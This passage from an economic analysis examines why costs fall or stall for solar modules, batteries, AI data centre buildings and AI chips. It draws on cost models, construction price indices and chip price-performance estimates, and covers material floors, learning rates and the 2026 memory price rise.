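The last column mostly reflects the first period, because the shares are percentages of dollars saved and $25 of the $28 saved came before 2001. The cost still fell almost fourfold after 2001, and as the product matured, larger plants became by far the biggest source of savings.

Kavlak and colleagues also sorted these changes by the activity behind them. They attribute 59% of the fall to research and development, 22% to economies of scale and 7% to learning by doing, which they define narrowly as small improvements from routine production. Most of the rest came from the chip industry, which supplied early solar firms with rejected wafers and manufacturing know-how. By this account, factory practice caused little of the fall, even though the fall looks like an experience curve. Growing sales still helped by funding large plants and private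 research. If companies did half of the research, policies that enlarged the market caused about 60% of the fall.

These shares depend on the cost equation. An earlier study by Gregory Nemet attributed 46% of the decline from 1980 to 2001 to larger plants, compared with 8% here, but it assumed that all costs depended on plant size and left out materials other than silicon. Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, objected that the method misses chance encounters of people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. The criticism is fair within limits, because the method shows which variables changed but not whether they would have changed in a different history. The finding that many different improvements contributed is more certain than any single percentage.

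Several of those improvements cannot go on for long. Yield had already reached 95% by 2012. Efficiency had reached 15.2% and could not quite double again, because physics limits a conventional silicon cell to about 29%. Extending the trend beyond 2012 therefore meant relying more on plant size, cheaper materials and new cell designs.

### Where costs meet a limit

A high material share does not prove that a cost is near its floor. Materials made up 69% of a solar module's cost in 1980 and 65% in 2012, but their cost fell from about $20 per watt to about $0.70. The whole module cost $1.08 per watt in 2012, far less than its materials alone had cost in 1980. Materials cost less because each watt needed roughly one-fifteenth as much silicon, the price of silicon dropped almost fivefold, and the other materials became cheaper too. Forecasters therefore need to estimate both the amount of material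 per unit of function and the price per kilogram.

Physical laws also limit how far the energy used in computing can fall. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is the Boltzmann constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) lists the energy used by chips built with CMOS, the standard transistor technology. Switching one logic gate takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, or 35,000 to 35 million times the Landauer minimum. Reading a bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, well over a billion times the minimum. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory uses more than 500 times as much energy as a 16-bit calculation, so engineers can still save a lot of energy by moving data over shorter distances.

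*Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that no practical chip will reach Landauer's limit, because the computation would have to run infinitely slowly. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) uses a higher minimum, the number of gates that must switch multiplied by the energy needed to charge each one. That energy depends on the size of the gate and the square of its voltage, so the minimum applies to only one generation of transistors. Landauer's limit itself applies only to computing that erases information, and reversible computing, which keeps it, could in principle use less energy. All of these limits are on energy use and do not set a minimum for the price of a chip.

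Motors and cables are much closer to their physical limits. Copper loses energy as heat because of its resistance, and halving the loss takes twice the cross-section of metal. The only common metal that conducts better is silver, by about 6%, at many times the price. The strongest magnets on sale, made of neodymium, iron and boron, already reach more than four-fifths of the compound's theoretical maximum magnetic energy, so a perfect version would shrink the magnet by less than a fifth. No stronger permanent magnet has replaced them commercially since the 1980s. These physical limits restrict how far costs can fall because they fix how much metal a given motor needs. Aluminium conducts about 60% as well as copper for the same thickness but weighs much less, so power companies use it for overhead lines, where there is space for thicker wire. Compact motors have little room for it.

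An hour of on-site labour tends to get more expensive, because employers compete for workers and wages therefore follow productivity across the whole economy. If wages grow 1.5% a year faster than inflation and a job takes the same number of hours, its real cost rises 35% in twenty years. The economist William Baumol used this to explain why live performances and nursing become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Retrofitting a building takes far more on-site labour than making a solar module in a factory. Companies can reduce the hours by moving work into a factory, and robots may eventually do some of what remains, so this limit depends partly on the cost of robots.

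### The battery test

Battery prices can directly test a forecast that relied on a material floor. In 2019 Hsieh and colleagues applied their two-stage formula to packs that use NMC, a cathode material containing nickel, manganese and cobalt. They estimated a learning rate of 16.5% for making packs but only 3.5% for making the active chemicals. As packs got cheaper, they expected active materials to grow from 12% of the pack price in 2015 to about half in 2030. They predicted a pack price of $124 per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with a range of $93 to $140 depending on mineral prices, while an ordinary experience curve with no floor gave $77. They concluded that NMC batteries were unlikely to reach $100, the price at which electric cars were expected to compete without subsidy.

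The table compares this forecast with the prices buyers have paid since. The prices come from BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) and the following year's survey, as reported in Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). The last column roughly adjusts for general US inflation to match the forecast's 2017 dollars. LFP (lithium iron phosphate) is a cathode material without nickel or cobalt.

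| Pack | Price per kWh when reported | In 2017 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for 2030, NMC with material floor | | $124 (range $93–140) |
| Forecast for 2030, no floor | | $77 |
| NMC, 2025 | $128 | about $98 |
| LFP, 2025 | $81 | about $62 |
| Average of all packs, 2025 | $108 | about $82 |
| Average of all packs, 2026 | $117 | about $87 |

Even NMC packs cost less in 2025 than the main forecast for 2030, and their price was close to the bottom of the forecast's range. Mineral prices explain much of the error. The main forecast assumed that cobalt would rise by $13.30 a kilogram every year after 2016, or about $120 a kilogram by 2025, but the actual price stayed far below the assumed one. The formula was sound, but its result depended on a commodity price that nobody could predict.

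The larger change was the switch to LFP, which pulled the average price well below that of NMC. Hsieh and colleagues had observed Chinese manufacturers moving from LFP to NMC because NMC stores more energy per kilogram. They also recommended cheaper chemistries to get below the floor, so their warning applied to NMC, not to batteries in general. In their data, the cathode, anode and electrolyte chemicals for an NMC battery cost $53 to $57 per kilowatt-hour. By 2026 a complete LFP cell cost $58 per kilowatt-hour, before adjusting for nearly a decade of inflation.

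Some of the fall in price was probably temporary. BloombergNEF attributed the low prices of 2025 partly to excess factory capacity and fierce competition. It expected another decline in 2026, but prices rose 5%, and packs for stationary storage rose 23%, because demand for storage had tightened the supply of LFP cells, materials had become more expensive, and China had changed its taxes. BloombergNEF's Evelina Stoikou told Kothari in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that such swings are typically too small to change the trend over five or ten years. The average pack cost $145 in North America and $88 in China, a gap that has little to do with minerals, since tariffs and local production add to the cost in North America.

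LFP also has a material floor, and lithium is a large part of it. Tian Qingjun, an executive at the Chinese energy company Envision, estimated that a fall in the price of lithium carbonate from about 210,000 to 80,000 yuan a tonne could cut the cost of a storage system by more than 15%, according to the Chinese business report *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (陆, 2026). A 15% saving from a 62% price cut implies that lithium carbonate made up about a quarter of the system's cost at the peak. Sodium batteries would avoid lithium, but in 2026 Chinese sodium cells cost $80 per kilowatt-hour, well above LFP cells. Cheaper ingredients lower the floor, but a new design needs experience and scale before its cost falls close to that level.

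In 2019, the possible substitutes were at different stages of development. LFP was already on sale, and many buyers could accept its drawback, a heavier battery for the same range. Lithium-sulphur batteries looked far better in theory, with chemicals costing only $14 per kilowatt-hour, but they lost capacity severely with use. A substitute already on sale is a good reason to doubt a cost floor, but one that still fails in the laboratory justifies at most a wider range around the forecast.

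## What does an AI data centre cost, and does the building get cheaper with repetition?

An AI data centre has both kinds of cost. A large one holds hundreds of thousands of processors, which are electronics, in a building whose cost is mostly cables, transformers, pumps and the labour to install them. Developers describe its size by electrical power, not floor area. A 1-gigawatt (GW) site draws about as much electricity as a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which presents the research group's database of the largest sites.

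### The bill for one year

Epoch AI also publishes a cost model of a typical site with 1 GW of computing equipment, owned and run by a large US cloud company. Its servers are all Nvidia GB200 NVL72s, cabinet-sized racks that each contain 72 AI processors. The modelled site costs $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt (MW).

The company buys servers and buildings once but pays for electricity continuously, so the model converts each purchase into an annualised cost by multiplying its price by a capital recovery factor:

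factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the discount rate, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require, and n is the working life in years. The result is the equal yearly payment that would repay a loan for the purchase, with interest, as a fixed-rate mortgage does. Epoch's factors are 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the building. A discount rate of about 6.5% gives both factors if servers last five years and the building about eleven. At a factor of 0.24, $30 billion of servers costs $7.2 billion a year, of which $1.2 billion is interest. Land does not wear out, so the model charges only the return that the money spent on it could have earned elsewhere.

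The electricity used in a year is

1 GW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7,090 gigawatt-hours, or 7.1 terawatt-hours

The 0.71 is the servers' average power draw as a share of their maximum. The 1.14 is the site's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment, so cooling and electrical losses add 14%. Epoch uses a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, based on what industrial customers paid in 2024 in the states where developers are building data centres. The year's electricity costs about $0.59 billion, only 7% of the total annual cost.

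Epoch's database gives a typical purchase price of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including land. The factors above convert this to about $9.0 billion a year before electricity, which is more than the model's whole total, so the model must assume somewhat cheaper equipment or buildings than the database does. In both, the building makes up about a third of the purchase price but only about a fifth of the annual cost, because it lasts longer than the servers.

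| Change to the model | Annual cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8.5 billion | |
| Servers last three years | about $13 billion | +50% |
| Servers last seven years | about $7 billion | −18% |
| Electricity price doubles | $9.1 billion | +7% |
| A $14 billion building costs 13% more | $8.7 billion | +3% |

How long servers stay in use affects the cost of a data centre far more than the price of power or of the building, and it is hard to predict. A five-year-old server may still work, but a newer one might do several times as much computing in the same space and with the same power. Whether the owner replaces it depends on how fast chips improve and whether the site has spare power.

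An earlier version of the model gave $10.8 million per megawatt per year. The newer version is for a site ten times as large, with a different type of server and updated prices, so the drop to $8.5 million can't be read as a yearly rate of decline.

### Why estimates of the purchase price differ

In 2025, Nvidia told investors that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the broker Bernstein estimated about $35 billion. Bernstein attributed the difference to Nvidia assuming later generations of processor, with more expensive racks.

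Analysts also mean different things by a gigawatt. At Bernstein's price of $5.9 million per rack, $35 billion buys about 5,900 racks, or roughly 170 kilowatts per rack for a one-gigawatt site. The rack itself draws about 130 kilowatts, which suggests that Bernstein counts all the power entering the site, including power for cooling. Epoch AI's $44 billion is for a gigawatt reaching the servers. Its estimate per gigawatt of total site power is closer to $30 billion, which is lower than Bernstein's. Epoch assumes that a site's total power capacity is about 1.3 times that of its computing equipment. This is more than the 1.14 in the electricity calculation because builders must provide enough cooling for the hottest day, while 1.14 is an average over the year.

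Bernstein's electricity bill is also higher, at $1.3 billion a year, which is the cost of running a full gigawatt every hour of the year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the site averaged 71% of its full power, as Epoch assumes for servers, the bill would be about $0.93 billion at the same price.

Estimates of a data centre's cost are less stable because the price of the chips includes a large profit. Bernstein calculates that graphics processors account for 39% of a data centre's purchase price and that Nvidia's gross profit makes up about 29%, or some $10 billion per gigawatt. Competition could reduce that profit even if chips cost as much to make. Using racks built around custom processors, which carry lower margins, would lower the total by about 19%.

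### What is in the building

Most of a data centre's construction cost is for equipment that supplies electricity and removes heat, and little is for the walls and roof. Transformers in a substation lower the high voltage of the grid supply. Switchgear, a set of large switches and circuit breakers, divides the supply among the halls and cuts off any circuit that develops a fault. Batteries and generators take over if the grid fails. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, which fans, pumps and chillers remove.

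The construction consultancy Turner & Townsend publishes the most widely used index of these costs. Its *Data centre construction cost trends* reports that American sites with liquid cooling cost 7% to 10% more than air-cooled sites of similar computing capacity. AI servers need liquid cooling because air cannot carry heat away quickly enough from their densely packed processors. The table applies the consultancy's cost shares to an air-cooled building that costs $100 and a liquid-cooled one that costs $108.50, the middle of the range.

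| Part of the building | Air-cooled | Liquid-cooled | Share of liquid-cooled cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's site costs and fees | $10 | $11 | 10% |
| Structure and architecture | $14 | $10 | 9% |
| Mechanical work, mainly cooling | $22 | $36 | 33% |
| Electrical work | $54 | $52 | 48% |

Mechanical work costs over 60% more in the liquid-cooled building, but denser racks need less floor space, so the structure costs about $4 less. Electrical work is also slightly cheaper. Turner & Townsend explain that some AI sites can manage with less backup power than a cloud data centre, because interrupting a training run does less damage than interrupting a bank or hospital system. The premium for liquid cooling is therefore modest and comes from a one-off change of design, so it cannot explain costs that rise every year.

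### What the price records show

Turner & Townsend price the same kind of data centre in many cities each year. The 2026 edition, the tenth, covers 62 markets and uses a standard 60 MW design (Technical Review Middle East, *Middle East ranked most cost-competitive for data centre builds*). Using one design makes the years easier to compare, but it doesn't show any saving from building larger sites. The index measures the price a developer pays, including the contractor's margin and an allowance for unexpected costs (Global Construction Review, 2025).

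The property firm JLL reports in its *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* that the world average cost rose from $7.7 million per megawatt in 2020 to $10.7 million in 2025. The figures cover the shell and core of a 50 MW air-cooled building, without land or computing equipment. Another property firm, Cushman & Wakefield, publishes an average for the United States and Canada, which rose 21% between its guides of late 2024 and August 2026, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* and IREI's *Data center construction costs rise 21% per-MW* (2026). For comparison, the contractor Turner, which is unrelated to Turner & Townsend, publishes an index for American buildings of all kinds. Bousquin (2026), in *Turner's cost benchmark surged 5.2% in Q2*, attributes its latest rise mainly to demand for skilled labour.

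| Record | Period | Rise per year |
|---|---|---|
| Turner & Townsend, world average | 2022 to 2023 | 6% |
| Turner & Townsend, world average | 2024 | 9.0% |
| Turner & Townsend, world average | 2025 | 5.5% |
| Turner & Townsend, United States | 2026 | 13% |
| JLL, world average | 2020 to 2025 | 7% |
| Cushman & Wakefield, US and Canada | late 2024 to August 2026 | about 12% |
| Turner, all US buildings | year to mid-2026 | 5.2% |

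US data centre construction costs rose 13%, more than twice the global rate, according to International Business Times' *US Data Center Construction Costs Surge 13%* (2026). Silicon Valley's costs rose by the same percentage, from $13.3 per watt in the 2025 index to $15.01 in the 2026 one, as reported in CairoScene's *Middle East Ranked Cheapest Region to Build Data Centres* (2026). Tokyo, the most expensive market in both years, rose from $15.2 to $18.28. Comparisons between countries are less reliable because the index is in dollars, so a weaker dollar makes foreign cities look more expensive even if local prices have not changed.

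None of these records shows a year in which data centres became cheaper to build. General inflation accounts for part of the increase. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2020 and 2025, while JLL's average rose 39%, which leaves a real increase of around 12%, or a little over 2% a year. Cost per watt also hides an improvement, because the building's cost per calculation falls whenever chips do more work per watt.

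### Transformers, copper and electricians

CRE Daily reports that switchgear prices have climbed 60% and that power infrastructure is the largest item in Cushman & Wakefield's costs, at 21%. If everything in that category had become 60% more expensive since the previous guide, a building that cost $100 then would cost $121 now, and its power equipment would have risen from about $15.90 to $25.40. That would explain about $9.50 of the $21 increase, or slightly less than half. The rest would have to come from other equipment, labour, land and margins.

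Materials and factory capacity both affect the price of transformers. The US producer price index for transformers rose by more than 60% between 2020 and 2024. A transformer is mostly copper or aluminium wire wound around a core of special steel, and physics limits how much of either can be removed. The steel can carry a magnetic field of only about 2 tesla before it saturates, and thinner wire wastes more energy as heat. Manufacturers have been refining this design for well over a century, so another year of production adds very little to their experience.

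Larger transformers use less material per unit of power. A transformer's power rating grows roughly with the fourth power of its length, because the core and the space for windings both grow in cross-section, while its weight grows only with the cube. Doubling the rating therefore cuts the metal needed per megawatt by about 16%, and replacing four smaller units with one large one cuts it by about 29%. A gigawatt campus can get this reduction only once, by moving to larger units, and very large transformers are hard to transport.

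Raw copper accounts for little of the increase. The copper industry's standard example is a Microsoft data centre near Chicago that used about 27 tonnes per megawatt. At $10,000 a tonne, that is $270,000, or a little over 2% of a building that costs $12 million per megawatt. If the price of copper doubled, the building would cost about 2% more, plus whatever suppliers added to cover their own risk. The metal sets a floor on the building's cost, but that floor is far below the current price.

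Copper use can also fall. At a higher voltage, the same power needs less current, so the conductors can be thinner. Server makers plan to move racks to 800 volts from 2027 for this reason. Bernstein expects the change to raise spending on power components inside the rack to as much as seven or eight times today's level, which would offset some of the saving on copper.

The labour shortage may outlast the equipment shortage. A manufacturer can enlarge a factory in two or three years, while an American electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five. In *Data Centre boom raises costs across Construction markets*, Iacobacci (2026) found that building costs in the main US data centre markets were rising at about twice the national average. Data centres compete for the same electricians and cooling technicians as power stations and transmission lines, and Iacobacci expects the pressure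 to persist for the rest of the decade.

#### Why buyers pay

Buyers are unusually willing to pay these prices because a late building can leave expensive servers idle. Servers worth $30 billion have an annualised cost of about $600 million a month, whether or not they are running. That is about 4% of the cost of a $14 billion building, so a company whose servers have already arrived comes out ahead if paying 4% more for the building opens it more than a month earlier. Bernstein puts transformers at about 5% of a site's total purchase price, so even a 60% surcharge on them would cost around $1 billion, less than two months of idle servers.

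DCNN's *Global data centre build-out projected to require $3tn* reports that more than half of the data centre projects under way in 2025 ran at least three months late, although developers were ordering materials up to two years ahead. The average lead time for equipment was 33 weeks, 50% longer than before 2020. In Turner & Townsend's 2026 survey, 52% of respondents said a grid connection typically takes one to two years, and 32% said it takes longer. A contractor in this market can raise its prices without losing the job. International Business Times reports that contractors are now building extra financial protection into their bids, which raises the price a developer pays even when the labour and materials stay the same.

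### What repetition could save

Data centres seem well suited to getting cheaper with repetition, because a large campus consists of near-identical halls and companies build many campuses at once. Developers can take advantage of this by building larger sites, repeating a design, or moving work into factories.

Larger data centres cost less per megawatt, but the saving is limited. *How scale and occupancy shape data center and colo economics* (Rogers, 2026) gives average US costs of $13 million per megawatt for sites of 1 to 5 MW, $11.7 million for 5 to 20 MW and $10.3 million for anything larger. The largest sites cost 21% less per megawatt than the smallest, although they are often more than ten times the size. The six-tenths rule from chemical engineering would predict a 60% saving per megawatt for a tenfold increase in size. Data centres save less because a larger one mostly contains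 more copies of the same equipment. Cushman & Wakefield's average rose 21% in less than two years, enough to cancel almost all of the saving from size.

Filling the building matters more than enlarging it. In Rogers' model, a company that runs its own data centre pays, relative to renting space from a large specialist,

relative cost = S × 0.9 ÷ O

where S adjusts for size (1.26 for a small site, 1.0 for a large one), 0.9 removes the specialist's 10% profit margin, and O is the share of the capacity in use. A 4 MW site that is 40% full costs 2.8 times as much per unit as renting. At 80% full it costs 1.4 times as much. Rogers based the size adjustment on construction costs alone and considers it conservative, since large operators probably save on purchasing and staff too.

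Repeating a design helps most when suppliers and workers are new to it. Lagos was the seventh most expensive city in Turner & Townsend's 2024 index because developers had to set up supply chains and find expertise there. A year later it had dropped to 27th, at $10.5 per watt. Turner & Townsend expects costs in other new markets to spike and then return to normal in the same way. Lagos is now close to Paris and Amsterdam, which are both at $10.8 per watt, so this kind of learning brings a new market's costs down to the level of established markets but doesn't lower costs in the established ones.

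Chip designs also change too quickly for builders to get the full benefit of repetition. Liquid cooling and 800-volt racks both require a new layout of pipes, pumps or power equipment, so part of what a crew learned on the last hall no longer applies. Malhotra and Schmidt argue that customised products get cheaper slowly with repetition, and this fits data centres, although their design varies more over time than from place to place.

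#### Prefabricated modules

The most promising change is to move work off the site. A factory can mount switchgear, batteries or cooling pumps on a steel frame, wire and test them, and deliver the finished module by lorry for the site crew to connect. The factory repeats the same task many times, and it can be in a region where electricians are easier to hire. But the developer pays for the frame, the transport and the cranes, and must settle the design earlier. Speed is the best-documented benefit so far. Building Design+Construction's *U.S. data center construction costs for 2026* (2026) reports that modular construction is shortening delivery times, which is valuable in itself when servers are ready to install.

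A rough calculation shows how much learning in factories could lower the cost of the building. In Bernstein's breakdown, generators and turbines, transformers, backup batteries and cooling equipment add up to about 19% of the total purchase price, while everything other than computing hardware makes up about 42%. Factory-made equipment is therefore roughly 45% of the cost of the building. Suppose that this 45% follows an experience curve, with cumulative output doubling every three years, and that the other 55%, mostly labour and site work, becomes 1.5% more expensive each year after inflation.

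| Learning rate on equipment | Equipment after ten years | Everything else | Building that cost $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $45 | $64 | $109 |
| 10% | $32 | $64 | $95 |
| 20% | $21 | $64 | $85 |

Even with a learning rate close to that of solar modules, the building would become only 15% cheaper in a decade. That estimate is generous, because cumulative output of transformers and diesel generators, which factories have made for generations, takes far longer than the assumed three years to double. For much larger savings, prefabrication would have to reduce the 55% as well, by moving hours of wiring and pipework from the site into factories. Each hour moved lowers the cost once and also adds to the part of the cost that can keep falling.

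### Shortage or the normal pattern?

Construction productivity has a poor record. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2023) found that value added per American construction worker was more than 30% lower in 2020 than in 1970, while productivity in the rest of the economy had grown greatly. Economists had suspected that the statistics were misleading, since it is hard to adjust building prices for quality. Goolsbee and Syverson therefore also counted houses built per worker, and found stagnation or decline there too. McKinsey's *Reinventing construction* (2017) found slow growth worldwide, with output per hour in construction rising about 1% a year over two decades, against 2.8% in the whole economy and 3.6% in manufacturing.

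These rates imply that the real cost of any building rises slowly. If construction wages keep pace with the 2.8% and output per hour grows by 1%, the labour for a given building costs about 1.8% more each year. If labour makes up 40% of the total cost and material prices rise with general inflation, the building costs about 0.7% more each year in real terms.

The decade before the present boom looks much like that. The 13% rise in 2026 was about three times the average of the past ten years, so the average was a little over 4% a year. US consumer prices rose by a little over 3% a year in the same period, leaving a real increase of about 1% a year. The underlying rate was probably lower, because the ten years include the surge in material prices after the pandemic and the start of the AI boom.

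Most of the 2026 increase therefore seems to come from a shortage. Data centre costs in the US rose more than twice as fast as costs for buildings in general, and fastest where developers were competing for the same workers. Worldwide, the pressure may be easing. In the 2025 survey, 68% of respondents reported that bids had risen by more than about 6%, compared with 52% in 2026.

Prices in China also suggest that American costs are well above any lasting minimum. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400 MW data centre costs about $2.4 billion to build there ($6 million per megawatt) and $4 billion in the US ($10 million per megawatt). Turner & Townsend's figure for Shanghai is close, at $5.79 million per megawatt. Physics and the world price of copper are the same in both countries, so the gap must come from wages, domestic equipment, regulation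 and margins. American developers cannot easily copy most of these Chinese advantages. KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the global data centre market* (2026), which concentrates on European cloud sites, found that equipment prices varied little between markets because the same international suppliers served all of them, while construction prices varied widely with wages, the number of available contractors and local rules.

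Costs would stay above their level of a few years ago even after the shortage ended. If US costs had risen 4.3% in 2026 instead of 13%, they would be about 8% lower. Prices could fall by that much if contractors and equipment makers lost their bargaining power, and by somewhat more if the excess from earlier years also disappeared. After that, judging by the history of construction costs, the real cost per watt would probably stay roughly level or rise by about 1% a year, unless factories took over much more of the work.

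## Do AI chips and memory still follow the electronics curve?

Computing hardware makes up about two-thirds of the upfront cost of an AI data centre, so its price matters more than the price of the building. Until the end of 2025, AI chips became cheaper about as fast as earlier computer hardware had. Then the price of memory multiplied within a year, and server makers began to pass the increase on to customers.

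### What a dollar of AI chips buys

Epoch AI estimates how much computing the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought in each quarter since 2023. It combines 24 chips in one formula:

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

Weighted by what buyers spent on each chip, performance per dollar grew 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The price of a fixed amount of computing therefore fell by about 33% a year, close to DRAM's historical rate of 36%.

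The path was very uneven. The table combines Epoch's estimates for individual chips. The H100 was Nvidia's main AI chip in 2023 and most of 2024, and the Blackwell generation replaced it.

| Quarter | Spending (2025 dollars) | Share spent on Blackwell | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | $3.8 billion | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | $26.9 billion | 0% | 0.98 |
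| Q4 2024 | $38.5 billion | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | $42.9 billion | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | $60.1 billion | 79% | 2.32 |

An AI chip's price barely changes during its life, and most of the saving comes when a new design replaces it, whereas solar panels get cheaper gradually as factories improve. Until mid-2024, when most of the spending went to the H100, performance per dollar grew only 6% a year. The H100's price fell from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. After mid-2024, performance per dollar doubled within a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. By late 2025 most of them had moved, and performance per dollar rose only about 2% from the third quarter to the fourth.

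Epoch calculated its interval by resampling the twelve quarters, which contain only one big change of chip generation, so the interval understates the uncertainty in the long-run rate. Rates measured over longer periods differ. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year. Yet Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, does about 37 times as much computing per dollar as its P100 from 2016, or 49% more each year.

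#### What the measure leaves out

Performance here means the peak number of operations a chip can do each second under ideal conditions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Including the bits prevents a chip from appearing better just because it uses less precise numbers. Lower precision has made chips faster, since halving it roughly doubles the number of operations per second, but little of that gain is left because the usual number formats for AI have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

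Peak performance also doesn't account for how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory, which often limits how fast it can run a trained model. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The same spending paid for both increases, so performance per dollar probably improved faster for agents than the main series suggests.

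Epoch uses a single price for nearly every chip, which leaves out later discounts and surcharges. For Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, this is the price outside customers pay, including the seller's profit. Google and Amazon mostly use their chips themselves, so Epoch counts only what they pay their manufacturing partners. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%. If that margin applies to the GB300, the chip costs about a quarter of its price to make, and it would give more performance per dollar of production cost than the TPU v6e.

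The series ends in the last quarter of 2025 because Epoch's sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete, so it stops just before the steepest part of the memory price rise. The market research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave 49% a year as the current trend, but that figure reflects a period when memory was much cheaper.

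### What is inside an AI chip

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. Logic dies do the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside them, made of DRAM chips stacked so that they can feed the logic quickly. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the logic dies and joins them to the memory using CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), its version of a process called advanced packaging.

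Epoch AI estimated how much Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon spent on each component. The first two columns of figures in the table show how the shares changed. The last column is a rough calculation of where $100 of a buyer's money goes. The four designers spent about $52 billion on components in 2025, and buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips, so components account for about $27 of every $100 buyers spent.

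| Part | Share of component spending, early 2024 | Share of component spending, late 2025 | Out of $100 paid for the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 52% | 63% | $17 |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% | $3 |
| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% | $4 |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% | $3 |
| Designer's margin and other costs | | | $73 |

The last column is approximate because buyers' spending includes some Chinese chips that the component estimate leaves out, and some of the components bought in 2025 went into chips sold in 2026. The column also covers only the chip itself, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* leaves out the network switches, ordinary processors, cooling and power equipment needed for a working system.

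Uncertainty in the estimates probably doesn't explain the rise in memory's share of component costs. Allowing for uncertainty in memory costs alone, the share was 48% to 56% in early 2024 and 60% to 67% in late 2025. These ranges would overlap only if every component's cost were at an extreme of its estimate. HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase in component spending between 2024 and 2025. Much of this came from putting more memory on each chip, which rose from 80 gigabytes on an H100 to 288 on a GB300.

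#### Wafers and the cost of a transistor

TSMC does not publish its wafer prices, but Epoch AI's estimates imply about $17,000 a wafer, mostly for TSMC's 5-nanometre family of processes. Epoch calculates that the four designers used about 12% of the world's 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers in 2025, or roughly 400,000, and spent about 13% of $52 billion, or $6.8 billion, on logic.

Trade press estimates put a 3-nanometre wafer at about $20,000 and a 2-nanometre wafer at about $30,000. According to TSMC, moving from 5 to 3 nanometres fits about 1.3 times as many transistors on a typical chip, and moving from 3 to 2 nanometres fits about 1.15 times as many. With these figures, the cost per transistor falls by about 10% in the first move and rises by about 30% in the second. Large customers may pay less, and costs usually drop as a process matures and fewer chips come out faulty. Even so, this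 is very different from the past, when the cost of a transistor fell by 39% a year for almost four decades. One reason is that the on-chip memory cells that take up much of a modern processor have almost stopped shrinking.

AI chips have kept improving without cheaper transistors. The doubling of performance per dollar from mid-2024 to mid-2025 came from better designs, from putting two large logic dies in one package, and from Nvidia's pricing. Smaller transistors contributed little, because TSMC makes the H100 and Blackwell on closely related versions of the same process.

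Logic accounts for only about $3 of every $100 that buyers pay for a chip, so a 30% rise in its cost would add about 1% to the price. Slower shrinking has a larger indirect effect, because if engineers cannot fit many more transistors on a die, they have to use more silicon, memory and power to make a faster chip.

#### Packaging and the designer's margin

Advanced packaging shows how quickly a bottleneck can ease when a manufacturer invests. TSMC could package about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, nearly five times as many. AI chips still used more than 90% of the world's supply in 2025, but packaging's share of component spending fell. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was as scarce, and AI chips used more than 90% of its supply by value. Advanced logic was much less of a constraint, because phone and computer makers use most of it and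 AI designers needed only an eighth.

The designer's margin is the largest part of a chip's price, and it can magnify a rise in component costs. If the price of HBM doubles and the designer passes on only the added cost, a $100 chip would sell for $117. If the designer keeps the same percentage margin, the chip would sell for about $163.

### The memory price rise

The memory shortage began with older types of DRAM, which manufacturers discontinued in the first half of 2025, and then spread to all ordinary DRAM, according to Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices*. Moving wafers to HBM made the shortage worse, because a gigabyte of HBM takes up about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM.

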